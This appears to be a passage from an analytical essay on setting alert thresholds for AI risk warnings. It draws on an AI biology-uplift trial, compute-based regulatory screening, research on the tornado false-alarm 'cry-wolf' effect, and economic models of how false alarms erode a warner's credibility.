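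The trial doesn't show that the alarm was false, partly because it was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Many participants may also have used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The group got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

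The trial does not show whether OpenAI's July 2025 alarm was correct. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, and the interval for the pooled estimate includes no effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone making a weapon would have to do. The results do make it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on a typical task.

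Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had expected 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group to finish. They overestimated novices in general and expected AI to more than double the success rate. Developers rely partly on expert judgement for precautionary ratings, and these forecasts are a reason to discount that judgement somewhat, though nine successes in total are weak evidence.

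### A cheap test before an expensive one

Running an eight-week trial on every model is impractical, so the usual solution is *two-stage screening*, in which a quick test is used to select the cases that need a longer one. OpenAI does this when it follows automated tests with deeper studies.

Legislators can do the first stage of screening with even less effort, using the amount of computation that went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would take about 12 days to do that many. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and calculating it doesn't require testing the finished model. Developers must assess the risks of any model that exceeds the limit, so a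 false alarm at this stage leads to an assessment rather than a cancelled product.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A computation limit flags 95% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. A full evaluation flags 90% of the dangerous models it examines and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Full evaluations | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
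| Evaluate every model | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 84% |
| Computation limit first | 117 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 36% |

Screening first avoids 883 evaluations and 88 false alarms but causes about one more miss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors do almost the same total harm either way (equivalent to 298 false alarms without the screen and 300 with it), so screening is better because it requires fewer evaluations. But if the limit caught only 80% of the dangerous models, the total with screening would rise to about 570, because the second stage evaluates only the models that the first flags. The first stage should therefore have a low alert threshold. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the harmless models that the first stage flags are also the ones that the second is most likely to flag, there will be more false alarms.

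A computation limit is flawed because it measures the computation used to train a model instead of the model's abilities. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can give models new abilities with less training than before. It therefore also tests updated models, and smaller models trained from larger ones, when their abilities jump unexpectedly. A fixed limit could miss such models, while catching more and more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper.

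After the first stage, the law relies heavily on the developers' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can comply with the European rules by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit such a policy. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Governments thus decide which models need an alarm but leave much of the choice of alert threshold to the companies.

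### Thresholds without numbers

Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight developers scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. None defined its acceptable risk as a combination of a harm's severity and probability, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may be more careful in practice.

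A few developers have set numerical thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI company Magic, whose threshold is a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI policy proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure. Numbers make a capability threshold clearer, but a developer still has to decide how sure it must be that a model has reached it.

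Jackson and colleagues object to treating a model as risky just above a threshold and safe just below it. They propose calculating the probability that a model crosses the threshold with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects the odds of another. In their example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, the nodes include how convincing a model's messages are, how well it picks targets and how good the defences are.

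A small invented network shows the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can write expert-quality phishing messages. If it can, there is a 30% chance that phishing will cause intolerable harm, and if it can't, a 5% chance. The overall probability of intolerable harm is 17.5%. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability pass, and 30% of those without it. The chance that it has the ability rises to 75%, and the probability of intolerable harm to about 24%. If better email filters then cut the 30% figure to 10%, the probability of intolerable harm falls to about 9%. A developer with an alert threshold of 10% could now cancel its alert even though the model hadn't changed, which a threshold based on ability alone would not allow.

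The numbers are hard to find. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on automated phishing messages, the same share as for messages from human experts and far more than the 12% for traditional attacks. Data on real attacks that used AI are much scarcer, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Where data are missing, the network uses expert estimates, and forecasts like those made before the biology trial would have made its probabilities too high. But the network records each estimate separately, so a later trial can be used to correct it. Jackson and colleagues accept that even a reliable probability wouldn't settle how much risk is intolerable, which they think society should decide rather than statisticians.

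## The cry-wolf effect: what research on disasters and security alerts shows

A developer that treats a model as dangerous whenever it can't rule the danger out will raise some false alarms, which may make people respond less to the next warning. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. The larger the effect, the higher the threshold for issuing an alert should be. Research on the effect has produced conflicting results. Much of it concerns American tornadoes, because warnings are frequent and the government counts how many prove false.

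### Why people stop responding

Carnation, a town of just over 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below a dam that holds part of Seattle's drinking water. In July 2020 a crew working on the dam's warning system set off the sirens by accident, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents rushed for higher ground and jammed the roads. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, it was the first of eight false alarms in four years. The mayor says that when he drives up to the evacuation site after an alarm, nobody joins him. One woman who had expected to drown in 2020 said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she suspected this was the wrong decision. But the director of the local senior centre said her organisation now understood much better how to evacuate.

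Unlike the cry-wolf effect, warning fatigue does not require false alarms. In the first ten years of America's emergency alert system for mobile phones, authorities sent more than 84,000 alerts, for everything from missing children to severe weather. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the State University of New York at Albany, worries that someone tired of alerts about missing people will opt out and then miss a tornado warning.

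Staff whose job is to answer alarms can develop *alarm fatigue*. Nautilus gives the example of intensive-care nurses, whose patients are at greater risk when repeated false alarms wear down the nurses' attention. A nurse can't opt out of alarms as a phone user can, and answering one may take her away from another patient. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites a 1995 experiment by J. Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought a real problem was. This is a poor strategy when they can't tell which alarms are real. If a quarter of the alarms are real and a nurse answers a quarter of them at random, she will miss three-quarters of the emergencies. She would do better to answer every alarm if a miss is more than three times as bad as a wasted trip, and none otherwise.

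The boy in Aesop's fable was lying, which gave the villagers another reason to ignore him. People who think a source is dishonest may ignore even its first warning, and a correct warning may not restore their trust. Raising fewer false alarms should weaken the cry-wolf effect, and sending fewer warnings of any kind should reduce fatigue, but neither will do much to persuade people who think the warner is lying.

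### Cancelled shocks and hurricane evacuations

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, began the scientific study of the cry-wolf effect with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his laboratory, he told people to expect a painful shock and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warning system less credible, according to Nautilus's summary of the results.

Breznitz's participants knew that the shock hadn't come, but someone who hears a tornado siren may never learn whether a tornado touched down on the other side of the county. A loss of credibility also does harm only if people then protect themselves less. Someone who only half believes a warning may still go down to the basement, since it takes little effort and staying upstairs could kill them.

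For years, researchers who studied real disasters mostly did not find the effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which earlier false alarms made no clear difference. In the best known of these, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied how people respond to repeated hurricane evacuation orders. Hurricanes may be a weak test of the effect because they take days to arrive, and residents can follow the storm on television rather than rely on the order alone. If the storm turns away at the last moment, they can also see why officials gave the order.

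### More deaths where more warnings are false

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from tornado deaths and injuries. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, varies across the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to test whether tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 harmed more people where the ratio was higher, with other factors held constant.

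The study found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher false-alarm ratio. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The result held when the ratio was calculated over different areas and periods. The national ratio fell during the study period, and the study estimates that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

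Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. In signal detection terms, the forecasters' alert threshold was already close to the best one, and only better evidence, a higher d′, would have helped. An analyst who ignored the cry-wolf effect would have advised the forecasters to warn more often.

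The method's weakness is that nobody observed people ignoring warnings. Lim and colleagues note that the analysis controlled for how often tornadoes strike an area, how strong they are and how much warning people had. But places with many false alarms may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how willing their residents are to take risks, and the analysis couldn't control for those.

### Asking people what they did

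Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. They interviewed 804 people after 17 such events, always within a month, and asked whether each person had done anything to protect themselves. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years.

Most people interviewed thought that false alarms were rare. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, but trust did. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. The interviews took place soon after major storms, which may have made warnings seem more accurate than usual.

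Yet people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. The results imply that someone with an 80% chance of acting would have a chance of about 77% if their county's ratio were 10 percentage points higher, and 69% if it were 30 points higher. The difference was larger for taking shelter than for milder steps such as looking for more information.

Trainor and colleagues describe this as the first direct quantitative evidence that the ratio affects behaviour, but urge significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Everyone in a county shares the same ratio, so the 804 interviews cover at most 17 different ratios. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, and the county ratios covered the year of the event. The same harmless storm could therefore have both raised a county's ratio and given its residents less reason to shelter,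 even if nobody there had lost faith in warnings.

Lim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. About a quarter lived in mobile homes, where tornadoes are especially deadly. Two of the surveys asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer was 39. The actual false alarm ratio in the respondents' counties averaged 87%, and it had almost no correlation with their answers.

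The real ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. The table shows how much the odds of acting changed when the county's ratio was 10 percentage points higher, calculated from both teams' published coefficients.

| Survey | Change in the odds of acting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
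| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The interval from Trainor and colleagues' survey is based on only 17 counties and should probably be wider, in which case the surveys might not conflict. A less likely explanation is that the southeastern counties were too similar to reveal an effect. About 30% of the respondents there lived in a county where every warning in five years had been false. But the width of the intervals already reflects this lack of variation, and an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues reported would probably still have shown up.

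Lim and colleagues also tested for something close to warning fatigue and found that the number of warnings a county had received made no clear difference either. But the average was only about 13 warnings in five years, which is hardly enough to cause fatigue.

Lim and colleagues also found, contrary to the fable, that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on warnings. So were people who thought warnings were more accurate. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. People who go to the basement every time may have more reason to notice when no tornado comes. In that case, acting on warnings makes false alarms seem more common, rather than the perception of false alarms making people act. Other surveys have found the reverse. Lim and colleagues cite one of students in Nebraska, by Jauernic and van den Broeke, in which those who perceived more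 false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

### How the results could all hold

False alarms could lead to more deaths by delaying people's response, even if they don't change how many people say they acted. Someone who shelters at once and someone who first spends ten minutes checking the sky will both say in a survey that they took shelter, but the second is more likely to die. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 55% of people said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do about the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Lim and colleagues also cite a study of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where residents accustomed to frequent false alarms were slow to respond. The woman in Carnation likewise said that she would wait, not that she would ignore the siren.

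Relying on people's own accounts may also hide the effect. The southeastern surveys asked about a tornado that could have been years earlier, and people who remember doing nothing may be reluctant to admit it. When Lim and colleagues asked people who reported doing nothing for their reasons, 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate, and 868 said they had judged from previous experience that they weren't in danger. Some of the 868 may have been remembering false alarms.

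The results about perceived and actual false alarms are easier to reconcile, because frequent false alarms could change what people do even if nobody can estimate what share of alarms are false. Before acting on an alarm, people often check what their neighbours are doing, a habit that disaster researchers call *milling*. If past false alarms have led most of the street to stop going to the shelter, a newcomer who has never heard one may stay at home too.

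Regional differences could matter too. Simmons and Sutter compared areas across the whole country, including some where warnings were fairly reliable, but in most of the Southeast nearly all warnings prove false. If people lose most of their trust in warnings as the share of false alarms rises from 40% to 80%, a further rise to 100% may change little. The casualty data also end in 2004, before the government began sending warnings to mobile phones.

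Together, the tornado studies suggest that a modest cry-wolf effect is more likely than none, mainly because the casualty data measure harm directly. They give no evidence that everyone stops responding to warnings, as the villagers do in the fable. In the southeastern surveys, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, though people don't always do what they say they will.

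### An experiment with unreliable forecasts

In the tornado studies, researchers could not choose who heard the false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, solved this problem with an online game for 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten seasons, players received 500 points, worth £5, and a forecast of the likelihood of extreme weather, which would wipe out the points. Before learning the outcome, players stated the most they would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer chose one season at random, and players were paid according to what had happened in it.

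The computer issued a warning whenever the forecast probability was 60% or more. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts. A second group received exaggerated ones and had false alarms in 48% of its seasons, compared with 13% for the first group. A third received forecasts that were too reassuring and missed 94% of the extreme seasons. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, although the players didn't know it. The table shows the average amount they offered for protection in that season.

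| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced the response to a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. Random assignment makes it hard to explain this drop as anything but a cry-wolf effect. The effect is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation, and players who had experienced false alarms still offered far more after a warning than without one.

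The fall was also much smaller than the warnings' record justified. In the first nine seasons, 42% of warnings came true in the second group, compared with 75% in the first. A player who relied only on that record, and cared only about her average winnings, would have offered about 211 points after a warning instead of 373, a drop of 162. The actual drop was less than a sixth of that. Nine seasons is a short record, though, and players could also use the percentage given with every forecast. LeClerc and Joslyn had found in 2015 that errors reduce trust less when forecasts state a probability.

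Misses changed behaviour more than false alarms did. Players who had experienced misses offered 32 points more when there was no warning, presumably because they no longer took silence as a sign of safety. They also offered 19 points more after a warning, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected misses to damage trust in the whole system. The researchers cite a survey by Ripberger and colleagues in which people who thought the Weather Service missed many tornadoes did trust it less and were less inclined to respond to its warnings. But the people surveyed were asked about imaginary tornadoes, while the players had money at stake.

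A warner who stays quiet to protect her credibility therefore also takes a risk. If the danger arrives, people may stop relying on her silence and start taking precautions all the time. Those precautions would be wasteful if she had missed only one unusual case, though sensible if she had often been wrong.

### What people count as false

The Weather Service counts a warning as false if the tornado strikes outside the warned area or at a different time. Residents may not consider the warning false if the tornado destroys houses just across the county line. The article *False alarms and close calls* argues that forecasters deserve some credit for such near misses, and proposes grading warnings on a continuum instead of counting each one as either right or wrong.

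When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them mentioned lies. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Most people therefore had an opinion about whether anyone was to blame, which the official false-alarm ratio doesn't measure.

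The idea that excusable errors do less harm than blameworthy ones is plausible, but it still lacks good evidence. A local agency in Hawaii was much to blame on 13 January 2018, when it sent an alert to every phone in the state that a ballistic missile was on its way and took 38 minutes to withdraw it. In a later survey described by Nautilus, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, but others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Among tornado survivors, Trainor and colleagues found no sign that a person's definition of a false alarm affected whether they took action.

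### From tornadoes to AI

People who hear AI warnings get even less feedback than people who hear tornado sirens. They can't see for themselves whether a new model has helped an attacker, and no agency announces that last year's warning was false. Southeastern residents believed that 39% of tornado warnings were false when the true figure was 87%, and the public's impression of AI warnings may be just as inaccurate. In the tornado surveys, people's impression of how often warnings were false depended partly on trust. A trusted laboratory might therefore raise many false alarms before people minded, while a disliked campaigner with a better record could get a reputation for crying wolf.

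If no break-in at a real company follows the Zero Energy warning, one listener may treat it as a near miss and another as a false alarm, just as people disagree about the funnel cloud. People who issue AI warnings can at least publish their reasons, so that listeners can judge whether a warning was sensible at the time.

The experimental results are harder to apply to rare events. Half the seasons in the British game were extreme, so even the group with exaggerated forecasts saw many warnings come true. Warnings that AI will cause a catastrophe have not come true, which makes them more like Carnation's siren, where response seems to have fallen by much more than 8%. Warnings about smaller dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking, can come true often enough for people to learn from them.

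Going to the basement during a tornado warning takes little time and protects the person who does it, while heeding an AI warning may require a company to delay a product for months, mostly to protect strangers. People surveyed by Lim and colleagues felt much more relief and gratitude after a tornado warning proved false than during the warning, and no more anger. A company that delayed a product over a danger that turned out not to exist is unlikely to feel grateful, and it has a financial reason to publicize the mistake. The tornado findings could easily understate the cry-wolf effect in such cases.

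The time available to respond has the opposite effect. A family that waits for confirmation of a tornado may die, whereas a government that doubts an AI warning can often ask a second laboratory to test the model. Greater suspicion would do little harm if it only made people check warnings more carefully and they had the weeks or months that checking takes.

Tornado warnings come from one official source, while AI warnings come from developers, government institutes, academics and campaigners. A listener who doesn't distinguish between them may hold one group's false alarm against all the others, much as a phone user annoyed by missing-person alerts may turn off tornado alerts too. Officials who have to read all these warnings are more like nurses who hear alarms throughout a shift than householders who hear an occasional tornado warning. The number of warnings could matter as much to these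 officials as the share that prove false, so a developer that never raised a false alarm could still add to their fatigue.

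## Formal models of how false alarms use up credibility

Because false alarms weaken the response to later warnings, anyone who issues warnings has to decide how much to hold back. Economists, engineers and weather researchers have modeled this decision mathematically. Each model requires an assumption about how listeners learn, and the simplest is that they count how many past warnings were true and how many were false.

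### A listener who counts

Suppose a listener has no idea what share of a new source's warnings will come true. She treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and updates after each warning by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The share she expects to come true, or the source's expected reliability, is then

(1 + hits) / (2 + hits + false alarms)

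This starts at 50%. After n false alarms and no hits it is 1/(2 + n).

| False alarms, with no hits | Expected reliability | Does she respond if she needs at least 10%? | If she needs at least 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 9.1% | No | Yes |
| 98 | 1% | No | Yes |
| 99 | 0.99% | No | No |

Two listeners who have heard the same warnings and trust the source equally can reasonably stop responding at different points. A listener gives up after nine false alarms if the burden of responding is a tenth of the harm it prevents, and after ninety-nine if it is a hundredth.

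The difference explains an exchange about Aesop's shepherd. An online essay about warnings of AI danger argued that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it. A reader replied that the ratio might be 100 to 1 for the shepherd but only 10 to 1 for his neighbours. The shepherd could then be right, by his own reckoning, to raise a twentieth false alarm, even though it wouldn't be worth answering for his neighbours. Nobody would come for the twenty-first, even if there were a wolf. Neighbours who learn by the formula above would stop coming after only nine false alarms.

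A shepherd who needs his neighbours' help should therefore use their threshold for raising the alarm. If he thinks a wolf is 5% likely, he would do better to stay up and watch the sheep himself. An AI evaluator has the same problem with a company that would have to delay its product mainly to protect other people.

Hits restore credibility. After each hit, the neighbours will tolerate nine more false alarms, and a listener who responds at 1% will tolerate ninety-nine more. But luck matters a good deal early on. If each of the shepherd's warnings has exactly a 10% chance of being right, there is a 39% chance that the first nine are all false, and his neighbours will stop responding even though he warned only when they would have wanted him to. Established sources are safer. A listener who has already seen four hits and four false alarms also expects half the warnings to come true, but she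 would tolerate forty more false alarms and stop responding only after the forty-first.

### What a false alarm takes from tomorrow

The evaluator's threshold in the earlier sections ignored all this. Suppose that a response costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the danger has probability p. Let K be the value that a false alarm takes away from her later warnings. If everyone responds today, her expected losses are

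Silence: pL

Warning: C + (1 − p)K

These are equal when p is

p* = (C + K) / (L + K)

With K at zero, this is the ordinary threshold of C/L.

In a two-day example, a response causes a loss of 1 and a missed danger causes a loss of 100. There is a 10% chance that tomorrow the evaluator will find clear proof of another danger of the same size. Warning about it would save a net 99, so tomorrow's warning is worth 9.9 on average. If a false alarm today would lead half her listeners to ignore her tomorrow, K is half of 9.9, or 4.95.

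Today she has a report with a 3% chance of being real. Considered alone, it justifies a warning, because the loss is 1 from responding and 3 on average from staying silent. But the 97% chance of a false alarm adds 4.8 to the expected loss from warning, bringing it to 5.8, so she should stay silent. The next table shows how her threshold for warning depends on the damage that one false alarm does.

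| Fall in tomorrow's response after a false alarm | K | Best threshold today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% |
| 8% | 0.8 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 4.95 | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.9 | 9.9% |

The 8% row is based on the fall in the British forecasting game, which followed several false alarms rather than one. With a cry-wolf effect of that size, she should still warn about the 3% report. Even if one false alarm destroyed all her credibility, she would need a probability of only about 10% to justify warning, so in this example protecting her reputation can never be a reason to wait for near-certainty.

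Her threshold also depends on the size of the later danger she is saving her credibility for. Suppose that today's danger would cause a loss of 10,000 and tomorrow's a loss of only 100. Even with a 50% fall in response, she should warn today at a probability of 0.06%. If tomorrow's danger is as large as today's, the threshold is 4.8%. It makes sense for her to stay quiet about a small danger in order to be believed about a large one later, but she gains nothing by staying quiet about the largest danger she ever expects to see.

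### Paté-Cornell on memory and lead time

The two-day example assumes that a warning is equally useful whenever it comes. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who later worked with Blum on the Pearl Harbor model, did not make that assumption in *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986). Her method combines a model of the signals with a model of how people respond, given what they remember about the quality of earlier alerts. A more sensitive system gives people more time to act but also raises more false alerts, which weaken the response in the long run. The method weighs these two effects and compares the warning system with other ways of reducing the same risk.

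In an invented example, a smoke alarm's sensitive setting gives 90% of the residents who respond enough time to escape, and a less sensitive setting gives 60% enough time. When the sensitive alarm is new, 90% of residents respond to it and 81% escape. If false alerts then cut the response to 50%, only 45% escape. With the less sensitive setting, 90% respond and 54% escape. A trial lasting a few weeks would therefore favour the sensitive setting, even though it saves fewer people once false alerts have reduced the response.

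### Roulston and Smith on impatient listeners

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, an alarm costs $60. The three sheep at risk are worth $200 each, or $600 in total, so the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. Villagers who stop responding after two or three false alarms are evidently not weighing the costs this way, and a forecaster has to allow for that.

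In the model, the forecaster's probabilities are correct, and in the simplest version every probability from 0% to 100% occurs equally often. Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who respond to a warning equals the forecaster's threshold, so if the forecaster warns at 30%, 30% of people respond. If responding costs very little, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%. The table uses their equations, with a response costing 1 and a miss costing 100.

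| Policy | Share who respond | False-alarm ratio | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | – | – | 50 |
| Warn above 1%, with perfect listeners | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| Warn above 1%, with impatient listeners | 1% | 50% | 49.5 |
| Warn above 58%, with impatient listeners | 58% | 21% | 31 |

Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, issued early warnings of severe weather only when the probability reached 60%. That threshold looks far too high for such damaging events, but Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance with warnings might justify it.

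The match is less impressive than it looks, because the model assumes that people are extremely unforgiving of false alarms. Only 1% of them respond to a forecaster who is right half the time, whereas players in the British game barely reduced their offers after a worse record. Roulston and Smith say that researchers don't understand well how false alarms affect people's response, and they also try milder assumptions. In one version, about 40% of people respond when the threshold for warning is 1%, and 79% respond when it is 30%. The best threshold is then about 30%, which more than halves the average loss compared with warning at 1%.

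They also try rare events, for which forecasters seldom reach a high probability. A threshold of 60% then makes sense only if listeners are very intolerant of false alarms, and even for them it reduces the average loss by less than 5%. These listeners respond only to nearly certain forecasts, which forecasters hardly ever issue for rare events. Raising the threshold therefore helps most when listeners are somewhat impatient with false alarms. It does little when they have almost stopped listening or don't mind false alarms.

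### Sobel on motives

The listeners in these models all assume that the source is honest. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Because only behaviour can show reliability, that person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies this kind of reputation model to users deciding how far to trust an AI agent's stated confidence.

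A listener might think a source is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who tells the truth about minor matters half the time. Three true messages about minor matters then raise the probability that the source is a friend to 89%. But if an enemy would always tell the truth about minor matters in order to be believed about a major one, the same messages leave that probability at 50%. Similarly, a developer that accurately reports its models' small faults has not yet shown that it would report a fault serious enough to stop a profitable release.

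A proven lie also damages credibility much more than a false alarm does. A listener who counts errors lowers her estimate of the source a little after each one, but if friends never lie, a single lie identifies an enemy, however good the earlier record was. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) points out that a listener can't believably threaten to ignore a liar forever when the liar is the only expert available, because both sides could gain from agreeing to start afresh. She therefore ends up with worse information than a believable threat would have secured. A listener with several independent sources is in a stronger position.

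Suspicion of bias can also give honest people a reason to lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but who might appear to be biased towards one decision. Recommending that decision makes her look biased even when it is the right one, so she has a reason to advise against it. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information. In the repeated version of the model, she protects her reputation only because she wants her later advice to have an effect. An AI researcher whom officials suspect of wanting regulation no matter what could face the same pressure when the danger is real.

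### Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang on withholding and exaggerating

The World Health Organization's alerts about pandemics prompted Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020), in *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, to ask when an agency should say everything it knows. Their agency privately receives early information about a recurring danger and issues warnings to a listener who can take precautions. The agency's reputation is the listener's belief about how accurate that information is. The best policy depends on it in a way that few people would guess:

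| Reputation | What the agency does | How this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Downplays the threat | Downplays more as its reputation improves |
| Moderate | Discloses everything | – |
| High | Sometimes exaggerates the threat | Exaggerates more as its reputation worsens |

Both distortions help the agency's future reputation, because listeners can use the outcome to judge the agency's information only if its message depended on that information. If an agency issued the same warning every time, a listener who knew this would learn nothing about the agency's accuracy from what happened next. An agency can therefore partly hide how accurate its information is by giving the same message in situations it knows to be different, which economists call *pooling*.

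The two-day example suggests another reason for downplaying. If only half the audience will respond today, a warning achieves half as much, but a false alarm may still do the same damage tomorrow. With K at 4.95, the threshold would rise from 5.7% to 9.9%. This does not explain why an agency with a low reputation downplays *more* as its reputation improves, though the agency may then have more to lose.

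Alizamir and colleagues say their result could plausibly explain some real false alarms and omissions, but they don't show that any particular agency behaved this way. If they are right, counting errors is less informative, because a listener who sees a false alarm from a trusted agency can't tell whether the agency had poor evidence or exaggerated on purpose.

### Trust that rises and falls

Roulston and Smith fix the response for each threshold in advance. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) instead let trust in flood warnings change with each outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. It stays the same when there is no warning and no flood. Preparedness depends equally on trust and on collective memory of past floods, which fades with a half-life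 of 25 years.

In one simulated run, a series of false alarms in the 430s used up much of the trust. A severe flood in year 452 then did more damage than in a version of the model that left out trust, although the forecasters had predicted it correctly. Sawada and colleagues call this the "implicit cost" of false alarms. Even when precautions were free, the forecasters did best with a fairly high warning threshold, whereas in the version without trust they did best by warning at almost any probability of a flood.

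Trust mattered more where high levees made floods rare, because people there had little memory of floods to guide them and forecasters had few chances to earn trust by correctly predicting one. Knowing which errors people minded also mattered more when forecasts were better. When a false alarm damaged trust eight times as much as a miss, the best warning threshold was higher, and it rose more with accurate forecasts than with poor ones. With poor forecasts, only a narrow range of thresholds worked, so forecasters had less room to adjust the threshold to their audience.

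Near the best threshold, moving the threshold hardly changed the simulated losses. Sawada and colleagues think this may be why surveys disagree about the cry-wolf effect. If a country's forecasters are already close to the best threshold, districts with somewhat more false alarms won't suffer much more damage, so researchers who compare districts will struggle to see any effect. Sawada and colleagues recommend following how people's behaviour changes after recent warnings, though this costs more than comparing districts.

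They acknowledge that the trust rule is an assumption, and it is a severe one. Finley's errors outnumbered his hits by more than three to one, so under this rule he would soon have had almost no trust left. The counting listener would put his reliability at 28% and keep responding at either of her thresholds. Whether Finley should have stopped therefore depends on which rule is applied to his record.

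### Do listeners count correctly?

The tornado surveys and the British game suggest that people underestimate how many warnings are false and adjust too little to the false alarms they do notice. Both errors favour the warner because they make K smaller than it would be if listeners calculated carefully.

Rare dangers may have the opposite effect. *Warning* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, treats it as established that people who decide from experience are not sensitive enough to rare outcomes. If one warning in ten comes true, a listener who remembers only the last ten warnings has a 35% chance of remembering none that came true. If one in a hundred comes true, the chance is 90%. A listener who concludes from this that the warnings never come true would ignore both sources, even though a 1% chance of a catastrophe may be well worth acting on. Giving people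 the figures helps only partly. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, note that people have a limited ability to process risks expressed as numbers.

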